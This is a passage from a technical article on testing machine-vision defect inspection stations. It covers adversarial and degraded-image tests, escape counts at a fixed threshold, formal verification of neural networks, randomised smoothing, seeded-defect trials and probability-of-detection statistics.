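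If a check fails, the tester has to work around the cause. If the cause is a rounded score, the tester can easily compute the gradient from the score before rounding. If a step inside the model has no useful gradient, the tester can replace that step with a smooth approximation while calculating the changes to the picture, then try the altered picture on the real model.

### Does the altered picture still show the defect?

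A worst-case test assumes that the correct verdict stays the same when the image is altered. If an attack erases a crack from the image, the model is correct to find nothing, and a tester who counts the attack as successful has wrongly recorded a model failure. This is a form of the *oracle problem*, the difficulty of knowing the correct result of a test.

*A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a water supply. An attacker closes a valve to cut off a district, then alters the data to avoid detection. If the alteration goes too far, it returns the valve setting to "open", and the detector reports no anomaly because there no longer is one.

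Their remedy was to train extra *support models*, of a different type from the detector, to judge each altered sample. If most of them called the sample normal, the researchers assumed that the fault was gone and removed it from the count. They tried this on sensor readings from a simulated chemical plant, with two detectors:

| | Convolutional network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|
| Altered samples that fooled the detector | 3,007,479 | 2,652,192 |
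| Samples left after the check | 2,545,456 | 2,382,082 |
| Share removed | 15% | 10% |

Without the support models' check, between a tenth and a seventh of the apparent successes might have been mistakes in the test. The check can also be wrong, because the support models were less accurate than the detectors they were checking, and an alteration that fools a detector may fool them too. In that case, the researchers threw out a real attack. On the convolutional network, the average successful change was 111% of the size of the original sample, so even the samples they kept may no longer have contained the original fault.

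With pictures, a tester can do part of this by arithmetic. A budget of b levels can reduce a contrast of c to c − 2b, so a budget of eight levels can erase a scratch with a contrast of 16. If inspectors on that line can reliably see a contrast of 10, the largest safe budget for this scratch is three levels.

The tester can also forbid changes to the defect and a margin around it, though this excludes some real attacks. For complicated defects, it is better to have inspectors check the altered pictures. They view these mixed with unaltered pictures of defective parts and pictures of good parts, without knowing which is which. An altered picture stays in the test if they still mark the defect in the right place. Of the altered pictures, inspectors need to review only those that fooled the model.

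When the inspectors can't find a defect in the attacked image, the tester should repeat the attack with a smaller limit on how much it can change the image, instead of dropping the part from the test. Faint defects disappear first, so dropping those parts would leave a test made up of easy defects.

The correct verdict is easier to establish in physical trials, because a sticker or a bright light doesn't repair the part. The tester can confirm beforehand, under a microscope, that the part has a crack. As in the fuzzing tests, the model then fails the test if it passes the part, even if the crack isn't visible in the camera's image.

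### Degraded images and the conditions a station promises to handle

Average-case tests also need limits, which come from the station's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which its maker says it works. The system should give its usual verdict under those conditions, and it should detect when they aren't met and hold the part.

*A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems* (Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj, 2021) describes a test generator intended for systems that inspect riblets, which are ridges about 50 micrometres high that imitate shark skin and reduce an aircraft's drag. The inspection system has to measure the surface's quality so that the operator knows when to replace the riblets. The generator takes pictures with known results and alters them. The system must return the same quality rating after a mild alteration and an error message after a severe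 one, such as substituting a black picture to imitate a broken lamp.

The riblet system wasn't ready, so they tried the generator on a general object detector with five everyday photographs. They also measured how much each alteration changed the picture, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for completely different ones. The score was a poor guide to the detector's errors:

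| Alteration | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pixels changed | 0.93 | Missed distant objects |
| Fog added | 0.41 | All correct |
| Picture stretched or skewed | 0.00 | One car labelled as a boat |
| Picture flipped | 0.05 | Only one object correct |

Five pictures are far too few to measure a detector's performance, but they show that a tester can't use this score to separate mild alterations from severe ones. The operational design domain is a better basis for that distinction, because it refers to lamps, lenses and speeds that an engineer can measure.

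Later work applied the method to the riblet software, which uses *photometric stereo* to work out a surface's shape from photographs lit from different directions. *Testing photometric stereo applications* describes image alterations, such as darkening and brightening, that simulate particular faults and changed the prototype's ratings. Wotawa, Jahaj and Brosch (2024), in *Evaluating Testing and Use of Photometric Stereo Applications for Riblet Inspection*, then checked whether the simulated faults were realistic. They rotated a real sample and changed the real lighting, and found effects similar to those of the same changes made in software. This supports using simulated tests for rotation and lighting, but not for dirt or blur, which would need their own comparisons.

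### Testing at graded strengths

Testing the model at several strengths of blur shows where it starts to miss defects and how much margin there is before that point, whereas testing at one strength shows only whether it passes or fails there.

The station's specification often determines how strongly to degrade the test images. If a belt moves at 0.5 metres a second and the camera's exposure lasts 0.2 milliseconds, the part moves 0.1 mm during the exposure. If each pixel covers 0.05 mm, the blur is two pixels long. If a worker raises the exposure to one millisecond to brighten the picture, the blur becomes ten pixels long, which could hide a fine scratch.

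The following table gives possible tests for an imaginary line.

| Condition | Specified limit | Strengths to test |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 2 pixels | 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 pixels |
| Glare | 1% of the part completely white | 0, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20% |
| Sensor noise | Typical error of 5 levels | 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 levels |
| Dirt on the lens | 0.5% of the picture covered | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 5% |
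| Misalignment | Part turned by 2 degrees | 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 degrees |

The tester uses the same good and defective parts at each strength, so that a change in the results comes from the condition rather than the parts. Some tests should combine conditions, since a dim lamp often comes with a longer exposure and more blur. The tester should also choose where to place glare and dirt. A randomly placed patch of glare covering 1% of a part will usually miss a small scratch, so some of the pictures should have the glare directly over the scratch. Turning or cropping a picture can push a defect out of view, so the tester has to check that the defect is still visible before counting a miss as the model's error.

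A student project at Carnegie Mellon University shows the effect of one graded condition, distance. Its system inspects aircraft surfaces with cameras and a laser line, which bends where the surface isn't smooth. The system found 93.6% of the defects at 1.5 metres and 76.2% at about 2.5 metres, so the share it missed rose almost fourfold. The students explain that many of the bends are less than one pixel wide at the greater distance. Tests at a few distances in between would show how far from the surface a drone could fly before the system missed too many defects.

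Baitieva and colleagues ran a broader test on twelve kinds of object, altering each picture with one or two random changes to sharpness, lighting or camera position. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.744. Another detector, RD4AD, fell from 0.907 to 0.486, which is no better than guessing. They also tested the eight detectors on photographs of aircraft engine blades taken with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle. AUROC fell by between 0.016 and 0.171, much less than with the simulated changes.

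The objects differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the simulated changes were also severe. Brightness could fall or rise by half. A factory that keeps its lamps within 10% of their normal brightness would learn little from that setting. The reported average also combines all the changes and strengths, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether to buy a better lamp or a firmer part holder. Baitieva and colleagues point out that the detectors' sensitivity can be used to detect changed conditions. If the scores of ordinary parts suddenly change, someone should check the camera before trusting the next result.

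### From benchmark to production line

PatchCore scores lower on VAD's real production defects than on public test sets, and the gap is wider for GLASS and SimpleNet, two newer detectors that do extremely well on MVTec AD. On VAD, Baitieva and colleagues measured AUROCs of only 0.792 for GLASS and 0.697 for SimpleNet. With misses limited to 2%, SimpleNet passed only 5.3% of the good parts. Both models are trained on artificial defects, which the researchers think don't represent complicated real ones well enough.

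Some of the gap arises because models sometimes get worse later in training, and many studies report the stage that did best on the test pictures. A factory can't choose this way because it doesn't have the correct labels for future parts. Baitieva and colleagues instead set aside 10% of VAD's training pictures to decide when to stop. SimpleNet reached an AUROC of 0.825 when they stopped it after about 12 rounds, compared with 0.684 after the full 160. Because the stopping point can matter this much, choosing it with the test pictures can greatly inflate a result.

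A buyer can keep back a set of pictures from the actual production line for testing the model and never show it to the developers. If the developers see the test results and adjust the model in response, the set gradually becomes training data and the buyer needs a new one.

### Finding the cause

An engineer can't tell from a poor result what to repair. *From Method-Centric Optimisation to Failure-Oriented Robustness* (Zhou, Ang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of poor results in turbine-blade inspection into three groups. *Distribution failure* comes from too few training images or too few examples of some defects. *Decision failure* comes from a training goal that doesn't match what the inspection needs. *Representation failure* happens when blur, noise or a similar fault removes information before the model runs.

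One study tested distribution failure with two sets of blade pictures. The first had only 247 pictures, and its most common defect appeared over seven times as often as its rarest. Adding altered copies to the training pictures raised the mean average precision on this set from 29.0 to 59.9 out of 100, and blending pairs of training pictures, a method called MixUp, raised it to 59.1. MixUp didn't help on the second set, which was more balanced and had 1,592 pictures, where the score went from 81.4 to 80.9.

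For decision failure, giving more weight to difficult and rare defects during training, without changing the model, raised the score from 58.8 to 71.0. Adding more complicated components to the model lowered it to between 22.6 and 34.2. Repeating the detection experiments gave identical results, but the settings were fixed, including the random seed in these training experiments, so this only shows that the computer did the same calculation again. Training with different seeds would show how much of a gain was due to chance.

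Representation failure is the group that matters most for degraded images, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Zhou and colleagues cleaned up CT scans with a neural network and measured how closely the results resembled clean scans. Their method beat a standard network by about 3 decibels, but they didn't test whether a detector found more defects in the cleaned scans. It might find fewer, since software that removes noise can also remove a faint crack, as the diffusion purifiers did. The next test should run the same detector on the scans before and after cleaning and count the missed defects.

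### Counting escapes at a fixed threshold

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a station uses only one. A more practical measure is the share of good parts passed when 2% of defective parts are missed, but it still lets the tester choose a new threshold for each set of results. In the simulated test of changed conditions, PatchCore's score on this measure fell from 40.9% to 14.2%. A real station would have kept its old threshold when the lamp dimmed, so the share of defective parts it missed could have risen well above 2%.

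On the imaginary line of 10,000 parts, the system rejects parts that score 0.50 or more. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Score | Good parts | Defective parts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 9,500 | 2 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 202 | 3 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 150 | 30 |
| 0.60 or more | 48 | 65 |

There are still 5 escapes and 198 false rejects. If two parts in the same row are equally likely to have the higher score, the AUROC is 0.983.

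Suppose a supplier alters the pictures of 20 defective parts from the bottom row so that they score between 0.40 and 0.50. All 20 pass, but the AUROC barely changes because they still score higher than about 97% of the good parts. Suppose instead that a lamp dims and every score falls by 0.10. The parts stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the 30 defective parts that scored between 0.50 and 0.60 now pass.

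| Case | AUROC | Escapes | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.983 | 5 | 198 |
| 20 defective pictures altered | 0.978 | 25 | 198 |
| Dim lamp lowers all scores | 0.983 | 35 | 48 |

The dim lamp is the more deceptive case because false rejects fall by three-quarters, which a plant manager might welcome as an improvement, while escapes rise sevenfold.

The tester should set the threshold on separate pictures, then count escapes and false rejects at that same threshold in every test, from clean pictures to the strongest attack. AUROC is still useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold. If the counts are bad but the AUROC is high, a new threshold may fix the problem. If both are bad, the model or the camera needs work.

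The counts should also be separated by defect type and size. In the example, 25 escapes might be acceptable if they are all light stains on a bracket, but 5 would not be if they are all cracks on a turbine blade.

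## Can robustness be proved instead of sampled?

An attack test can find a picture that fools the model, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such picture exists. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove mathematically that no allowed change to a given picture alters the verdict. This works for small networks, and for some larger ones if the allowed changes are simple.

### Local robustness

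The property to prove is *local robustness*. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, define it for a model that sorts pictures into categories. The model is locally robust at a picture x₀, with a budget of ε, if

verdict(x) = verdict(x₀) for every picture x that differs from x₀ by at most ε at each pixel.

For a picture of a defective part, an anomaly detector only has to keep its lowest anomaly score among all the allowed pictures high enough for the station to reject the part.

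A model can be locally robust on an image even if its verdict is wrong. For example, a model that passes every part, defective or not, is locally robust on every image. Testers therefore normally try to prove robustness only for images that the model already judges correctly.

There are too many allowed pictures for a verifier to check one at a time. If each pixel of a 32 by 32 grey picture may change by up to two levels, each pixel has five possible values, and the number of possible pictures has 716 digits. The verifier instead works with ranges of values, which cover all the pictures at once.

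### Two neurons, worked through

Suppose a picture of a defective part has only two pixels, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, and the model has two neurons:

- first neuron = max(0, 2a − b)
- second neuron = max(0, a − b)
- score = first neuron − second neuron

Neurons that replace negative results with zero are called ReLU neurons and are the most common kind. Here they give 1.3 and 0.5, so the score is 0.8. The station rejects any part that scores 0.5 or more.

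With a budget of 0.05, a lies between 0.75 and 0.85 and b between 0.25 and 0.35. The first neuron is then at least 2 × 0.75 − 0.35 = 1.15, and the second is at most 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. The score can't fall below 1.15 − 0.60 = 0.55, so the verifier has proved that the station rejects the part.

With a budget of 0.1, the same method gives a minimum score of 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is too low to prove robustness. No allowed picture scores 0.3, because the first neuron reaches its minimum when a is 0.7, the second reaches its maximum when a is 0.9, and a can't be both. Better verifiers avoid this problem by keeping each neuron's output as a formula in a and b. The score is then (2a − b) − (a − b) = a, which is at least 0.7, so the proof succeeds.

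With a budget of 0.3, b can be larger than a, which switches off the second neuron. The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If the neuron is on, the score is still a, which is at least 0.5. If it is off, the score is 2a − b, which falls to 0.4 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.6. The station would pass that picture, so the model isn't robust at this budget.

Splitting makes verification slow. Thirty neurons that could each be on or off produce over a billion combinations. Verifiers can skip many of these because a rough range often settles a whole group of cases, but nobody can be sure in advance that they will be able to skip enough.

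A verifier can prove the property, find a *counterexample* (an allowed image that changes the verdict), or run out of time or memory before reaching an answer. The tester can run a counterexample through the real model to confirm it. An undecided result is evidence of neither safety nor danger, so a test report should count it separately.

### The Airbus runway classifier

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified an Airbus prototype that recognises objects on the ground to help pilots while an aircraft taxis. It is not an inspection system, and Airbus doesn't intend to use this version in its products.

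The pictures came from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights. Each was a greyscale crop of 224 by 224 pixels centred on an object, which the researchers shrank to 32 by 32. The network had about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified each picture as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly (85.3%), and the researchers tried to verify only those.

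They examined three kinds of change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

- **Noise** changes each pixel independently, up to the budget.
- **Brightness** adds the same amount to every pixel.
- **Contrast** multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed average, 0.2585, by the same factor. A contrast change of 0.1 allows factors from 0.9 to 1.1.

Describing noise takes 1,024 numbers that can vary independently, while a change in brightness or contrast takes only one. The researchers added a layer in front of the network to convert that one number into the changed image, so they could use an existing verifier, Marabou.

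They needed fewer verifier runs because robustness is *monotonic*. A proof for a large budget also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample for a small budget also applies to every larger one. They searched a grid of five noise levels and six brightness levels, starting with the most noise and the least brightness change. After a proof, they filled in the lower noise levels and moved to the next brightness level. After a counterexample, they filled in the higher brightness levels and moved to the next lower noise level. This gave 59% of the answers without running the verifier, and a similar search for contrast gave 62%. The verifier still ran more than 17,000 times.

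The table shows selected results for each kind of change on its own.

| Change | Size | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |
| Brightness | 0.10 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.10 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.50 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
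| Contrast | 0.90 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The noise and brightness rows cover 1,097 pictures, because the analysis of the other 48 timed out.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is far more vulnerable to noise than to the other changes, which they find somewhat reassuring because outdoor lighting is unpredictable. It was certain in advance, however, that the network would do no worse on brightness than on noise of the same size, because making every pixel 0.1 brighter is one of the changes that a noise budget of 0.1 allows. The researchers also connect the noise result with camera sensors, but a counterexample may be a particular pattern that a real sensor would almost never produce.

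The smallest noise budget, 0.05, was also large. It equals about 13 levels on an 8-bit scale, while researchers attacking anomaly detectors allowed 2 or 8. The 235 pictures proved safe at 0.05 are therefore also safe with a budget of 2 levels, but the study doesn't show how many of the other 862 would be.

### What did not scale

A brightness proof took 70 to 84 seconds on average. A noise proof took about five minutes at a noise budget of 0.05 and half an hour at 0.10, and the researchers stopped any run that reached 6.25 hours. At the 0.05 budget, almost half the pictures remained undecided. Elboher and colleagues call limited scalability a significant challenge, and they left larger networks, higher-resolution pictures and simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast to future work. Because contrast multiplies the pixel values, they had to build a separate network for every picture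 and had no immediate way to combine contrast with noise.

Proving robustness could still be useful for inspection, especially for changes that one number can describe. If the brightness of a station's lamp may vary by 10% and the camera's pixel values are proportional to the light, every pixel is multiplied by the same number between 0.9 and 1.1. An engineer could try to prove that no brightness in that range makes the system pass a given picture of a cracked part.

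Picture size is a more serious obstacle. Shrinking a picture from 224 to 32 pixels a side is acceptable for recognising a lorry but could erase a scratch. The proof also covers only changes to the shrunken picture, so the tester would have to include the resizing step in the calculation to cover changes to the original.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for an undecided result, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

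Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. That total makes image verification look easier than it is, because one set of 1,080 problems in the track used text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

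The image problems give a better idea of the sizes involved. The table combines the descriptions by Kaulen and colleagues with those in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on everyday photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |
| Networks that generate and check road scenes | Up to 68 million | 5 |
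| ResNets on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Vision transformers on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |

The organisers accepted problems of these sizes, but a verifier may leave many of them undecided. In 2025, VGG-16 and the transformers were outside the main track, so the winner's 2,575 results don't include them. The number of free inputs matters as much as the number of parameters, so a network with 68 million parameters can be a reasonable problem when only five inputs vary. A 256 by 256 colour picture, the size Baitieva and colleagues used for most of their inspection models, has 196,608 input values, more than the largest VGG-16 problem.

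Some problems are simplified in ways that matter for inspection. The transformers were kept shallow and narrow enough to verify, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. Another problem uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier has to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the original object. An inspection team could seek the same proof for a crack.

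Camera movement is much harder to cover. In one set of problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Parts on the imaginary production line in the previous section could turn by two degrees, 8,000 times as much.

### Errors in the proofs

A verifier is software and can be wrong. In the 2025 competition, SobolBox, which takes samples and searches near the most extreme results, sometimes reported that a property held without proving it. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 of its answers as incorrect or missing a counterexample, compared with none for α,β-CROWN. To catch such mistakes, the competition includes problems with well-hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that claims a proof for one of them probably has a bug.

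These checks are becoming more important as AI systems write the verifiers. The team behind vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, says in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it built the verifier in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. A factory that relies on a proof could run a second, independently written verifier on the same problem.

Rounding causes subtler errors. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that changed the verdict on one computer but not on another. Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, while the station's processor rounds every result, so a score proved to stay barely above the threshold may fall below it in practice. A tester can allow for this by requiring a margin, such as a score of at least 0.51 when the threshold is 0.50.

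A proof also applies only to the exact network the verifier examined. Judging by its title, the 2026 study *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* concerns large differences in provable robustness between models trained from different random starting points. A station that retrains its model would need new proofs, and software that keeps adapting to inspectors' feedback would need them after every update.

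Developers can make proofs easier by designing the network so that its score can't change quickly. Suppose the score can fall by at most 0.5 for each unit of total change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). A defective part that scores 0.70 then stays at or above the threshold of 0.50 for any total change up to 0.4, and proving this doesn't require a search. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites a method of this type, LipNeXt, from a paper whose title describes scaling to models with a billion parameters. But the model has to be built for this purpose, so the approach doesn't help a factory that already has an ordinary one.

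### Estimating robustness with DEM

Katz and colleagues take a statistical approach with DEM (*DNN Enable Monitor*), which checks each output while the system is running. For every picture, DEM makes copies with small random changes to the pixels and counts how many get the same label as the original. If enough do, it accepts the label; otherwise, it flags the picture for a person to review. DEM needs no access to the model's internals.

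DEM is based on the idea that an adversarial picture often sits in a small region of wrongly labelled pictures, so many pictures close to it get a different label. Some categories are more stable than others, so DEM sets the size of the random changes and the required number of matches separately for each one. It chooses these settings in advance from ordinary pictures and pictures altered by PGD.

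The researchers tested DEM on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with two networks and 1,000 copies per picture. PGD could change each pixel value by up to 0.005, or about one level. DEM caught 86% to 99% of the altered pictures, depending on the category and network, while an older detector caught 30% to 57%. However, DEM accepted only 50% to 99% of the ordinary pictures. On one of the networks it accepted 99% of the frogs but 51% of the cats, so a person would have to check about half the ordinary cat pictures.

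The paper's introduction says that the best categories meet aerospace requirements, but its discussion of the results says that the categories as a whole don't meet certification standards. The second statement is much easier to accept. Katz and colleagues mention an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion per operating hour for the most serious failures. If all 1,000 random copies of a picture get the same label, we can be 95% confident only that no more than about 0.3% of its neighbours would get a different one. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion by sampling would take about three billion copies.

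DEM's count estimates the chance that a *randomly* altered copy gets the same label, not the chance that the label is correct. If a model's training data didn't include a certain kind of crack, the model may label the part good in all 1,000 copies, and DEM would accept the result. The count also doesn't limit what an attacker can do. An adaptive attack, which the tests didn't include, could search for an image whose altered copies mostly get the same wrong label.

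### Randomised smoothing

Random copies can also support a guarantee against every small change. *Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in its best-known form in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and uses the most common verdict. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get that verdict. No change to the picture with a total size below

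R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the most common verdict. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The software has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower value, and the guarantee has a small chance of error that the tester chooses.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Spread evenly over a 256 by 256 colour picture, a change of that size is only a third of a level per value. This guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of about 64 levels, enough to hide a faint scratch. Smoothing works with very large networks because it only has to run them, but it may miss too many fine defects.

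### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover these methods in a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which include verifiers. Another part, on statistical methods, has been in development.

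Part 2 describes a methodology and doesn't set a universal pass mark or size of change that systems must withstand. Two suppliers could both follow it, one proving robustness to changes of half a level and the other to changes of eight levels. A buyer should ask which pictures and changes the proofs cover, and how many results were undecided.

### Outside the proof

Even a successful proof usually applies only to a test picture, while the line photographs a new part every few seconds. Photographs of two similar parts can easily differ by more than two levels at some pixel, which puts the new picture outside the range the verifier checked. Running the verifier on each new picture would solve this, but the competition allows 100 seconds for each of its small ResNet problems, and a circuit-board component can be placed in under ten seconds.

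The proof also applies only after the file has been decoded into pixels. It wouldn't cover the JPEG that OpenCV decoded incorrectly in Stevens and colleagues' face-detection experiment, because the model received the wrong picture. Similarly, a valid proof about one blade's picture doesn't help if the software sends the model the previous blade's frame.

The proof also doesn't cover new kinds of defect. Proofs about images of known cracks don't show whether the model will detect a form of corrosion that appears in none of those images. The model might pass the corroded part, and a verifier could even prove that small changes to the image don't affect this wrong verdict.

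A proof that allows every pixel to change by up to two levels doesn't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels completely. The tester could instead allow any values inside a square of 10 by 10 pixels, but the proof would have to cover all 61,009 possible positions of that square in a 256 by 256 picture. It still wouldn't cover a larger sticker, or the shadow that a raised one casts on the metal beside it.

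## How is the whole inspection station tested, including its operators?

A cracked part can still leave the factory after the model classifies its image correctly, because a controller, a mechanical gate and often a person have to act on the result. To test all of these, the tester sends real items through the station and checks where they end up.

### From a refused image to the reject gate

Suppose a belt carries a cracked part at 0.5 metres a second from the camera to a gate 2 metres further on. The part reaches the gate after 4 seconds. In that time:

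1. The image file arrives incomplete, so the software refuses it and sets the verdict to "hold".
2. The software sends the hold and the part's number to the line's controller.
3. The controller uses the belt's movement to work out when the part will reach the gate.
4. The gate opens, and the part drops into a locked bin.
5. A sensor confirms that the part is in the bin.

If the network loses the message, the controller waits until its time limit runs out. A controller that lets a part through when no verdict arrives will then release the cracked part, although the software's log shows a hold. The gate can also open late. If the parts are 25 centimetres apart, one reaches the gate every half second, so a half-second delay diverts the good part behind the cracked one.

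A safer controller passes a part only if a "pass" message with that part's number arrives in time, so a part whose message is missing goes to the bin. A spring that pushes the gate towards the bin has the same effect in a power cut. To check the rule, the tester can unplug the cable between the inspection computer and the controller just before the camera photographs a good part. The part should end up in the bin. Using a good part means nothing dangerous gets out if the test fails.

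Harding and Hugo's guidelines on interpreting detection trials use the term *system boundary* for the parts of an inspection that a trial covers. If a trial starts with stored pictures and ends with an anomaly score, the camera, controller, gate and operator are outside its boundary. The trial's detection rate then applies only to the model, and the station's rate could be much lower.

### Mixing known defects into the flow

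In a *seeded-defect test*, the tester mixes items with known defects into normal production. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations*, part of an online handbook on damage in aircraft structures, recommends copying the real inspection as closely as possible, using representative specimens that contain cracks of known sizes.

On a factory line, the tester can give each seeded part a radio tag that the camera can't see. A tag reader after the gate stops the belt if a seeded part gets through, so the test doesn't cause an escape. Some trials should combine a seeded part with a fault from the earlier table of malformed images, such as a missing packet.

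Operators shouldn't know when a test is running, and seeded parts should be uncommon. People are less likely to find things that appear rarely, so a test in which one part in five is defective may overstate the share of defects operators find when the usual rate is one in a hundred.

### Probability of detection

A single detection rate hides the fact that large cracks are easier to find than small ones. Aircraft inspectors therefore use a *probability-of-detection curve*, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. When each trial ends in either a hit or a miss, a common form of the curve is

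POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀ / a)ᵏ),

where a is the flaw's size, a₅₀ is the size that the inspection finds half the time, and k sets how steeply detection improves. If a₅₀ is 0.5 mm and k is 3.17, the inspection finds 10% of cracks 0.25 mm long, 90% of those 1 mm long and 99% of those 2 mm long.

The true curve could be worse than the fitted one, because a trial includes only a limited number of cracks. Engineers therefore also calculate a lower curve, with 95% confidence. If the lower curve reaches 90% at 1.3 mm, they report 1.3 mm as the size the inspection can reliably find, written a₉₀/₉₅. According to *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data*, the results are valid only if the calculation converges and the curve fits the data adequately.

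NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of specimens needed. A full curve takes at least 40 to 60 flaws of different sizes, using the method in the US military handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (Department of Defense, 2009). A test at one chosen size takes at least 29 flaws. Both also need places without flaws to measure false calls, because an inspector who called everything flawed would have a perfect detection rate.

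### Why 29 out of 29?

If an inspection finds 90% of flaws of a certain size, the chance that it finds all of 29 such flaws is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

A weaker inspection would be even less likely to find all 29. So if the station finds all 29, the tester can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of flaws like these. With 28 flaws the chance is 0.052, slightly above the 0.05 limit for 95% confidence. A test plan that allows one miss needs 46 flaws.

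Good stations often fail this test. One that finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, so a failure doesn't prove that the detection rate is below 90%. The tester also has to set the number of trials in advance, because anyone who restarts the count after every miss will eventually get 29 detections in a row from a poor station.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the escape rate. If 1% of defective parts escaped, the chance of seeing no escapes among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So if none of 300 defective parts escapes, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence, the tester needs about 3,000 defective parts, again with no escapes.

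The trial must use separate defective parts, because photographing ten cracked parts 30 times each produces 300 pictures but shows little about how the station would handle an eleventh. The result also applies only to defects and conditions like those in the trial, so it doesn't limit how many defective parts could pass inspection when an attacker chooses the images.

Flawed specimens are expensive, so Koshti and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer than 29 of them. It uses the strength of each signal, since a signal far above the threshold is better evidence than one barely above it. The method requires the signal to increase with flaw size, so an inspection team could try it with anomaly scores only after showing that larger cracks get higher scores.

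### The aircraft laminate study

In *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data*, Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues (2023) used the 29-out-of-29 method on a model that looks for defects in ultrasonic scans of Airbus A380 panels, which are made from layers of aluminium and glass fibre. Of 343 scans, 99 contained at least one defect, such as pores, a fold or a foreign object. The best model classified 99% of the training images correctly in cross-validation, in which each image is used in turn as test data.

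For the detection trial, the researchers mixed 350 images of defects with 350 images of good material. Defect sizes, measured as the square root of the marked area, ranged from 6 to 383 pixels. They report that the model reached 90% detection with 95% confidence at a defect size of 20 pixels. Most of the misses were folds smaller than 8 pixels.

The trial doesn't support that claim well. The method needs 29 defects in every size interval, and the researchers chose intervals of 5 pixels, so covering the whole range would take about 75 intervals and nearly 2,200 defects. They made 145 artificial defects, enough for five intervals, by rotating, skewing and mirroring images.

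Many of the real defects were probably not new to the model either. Apart from a few other images, the trial used 189 defect images and 233 good ones from existing sets. That makes 422, exactly the number of images from which the researchers extracted features for training. If they are the same images, the trial partly measured how well the model had memorized them.

Prakash and colleagues intend the model to point out suspicious areas to a human examiner. Their trial tested only the model, so it gives no detection rate for the examiner and the model together.

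### How operators respond to alarms

Airport experiments have measured that combined rate. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested 100 professional screeners on simulated X-ray images, some of which contained bombs built into electronic devices. For two of the three groups, a simulated alarm system marked 75% of the bombs and raised false alarms on about 9% of the images without a bomb. Screeners had 15 seconds to clear each image or report it.

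The table shows the results for bombs. The last two rows are calculated from the others, and the final one assumes that a search finds every bomb.

| | Devices in separate trays | Devices left in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs that screeners reported | about 54% | about 39% |
| Bombs found if staff also searched every alarmed item | about 85% | about 80% |

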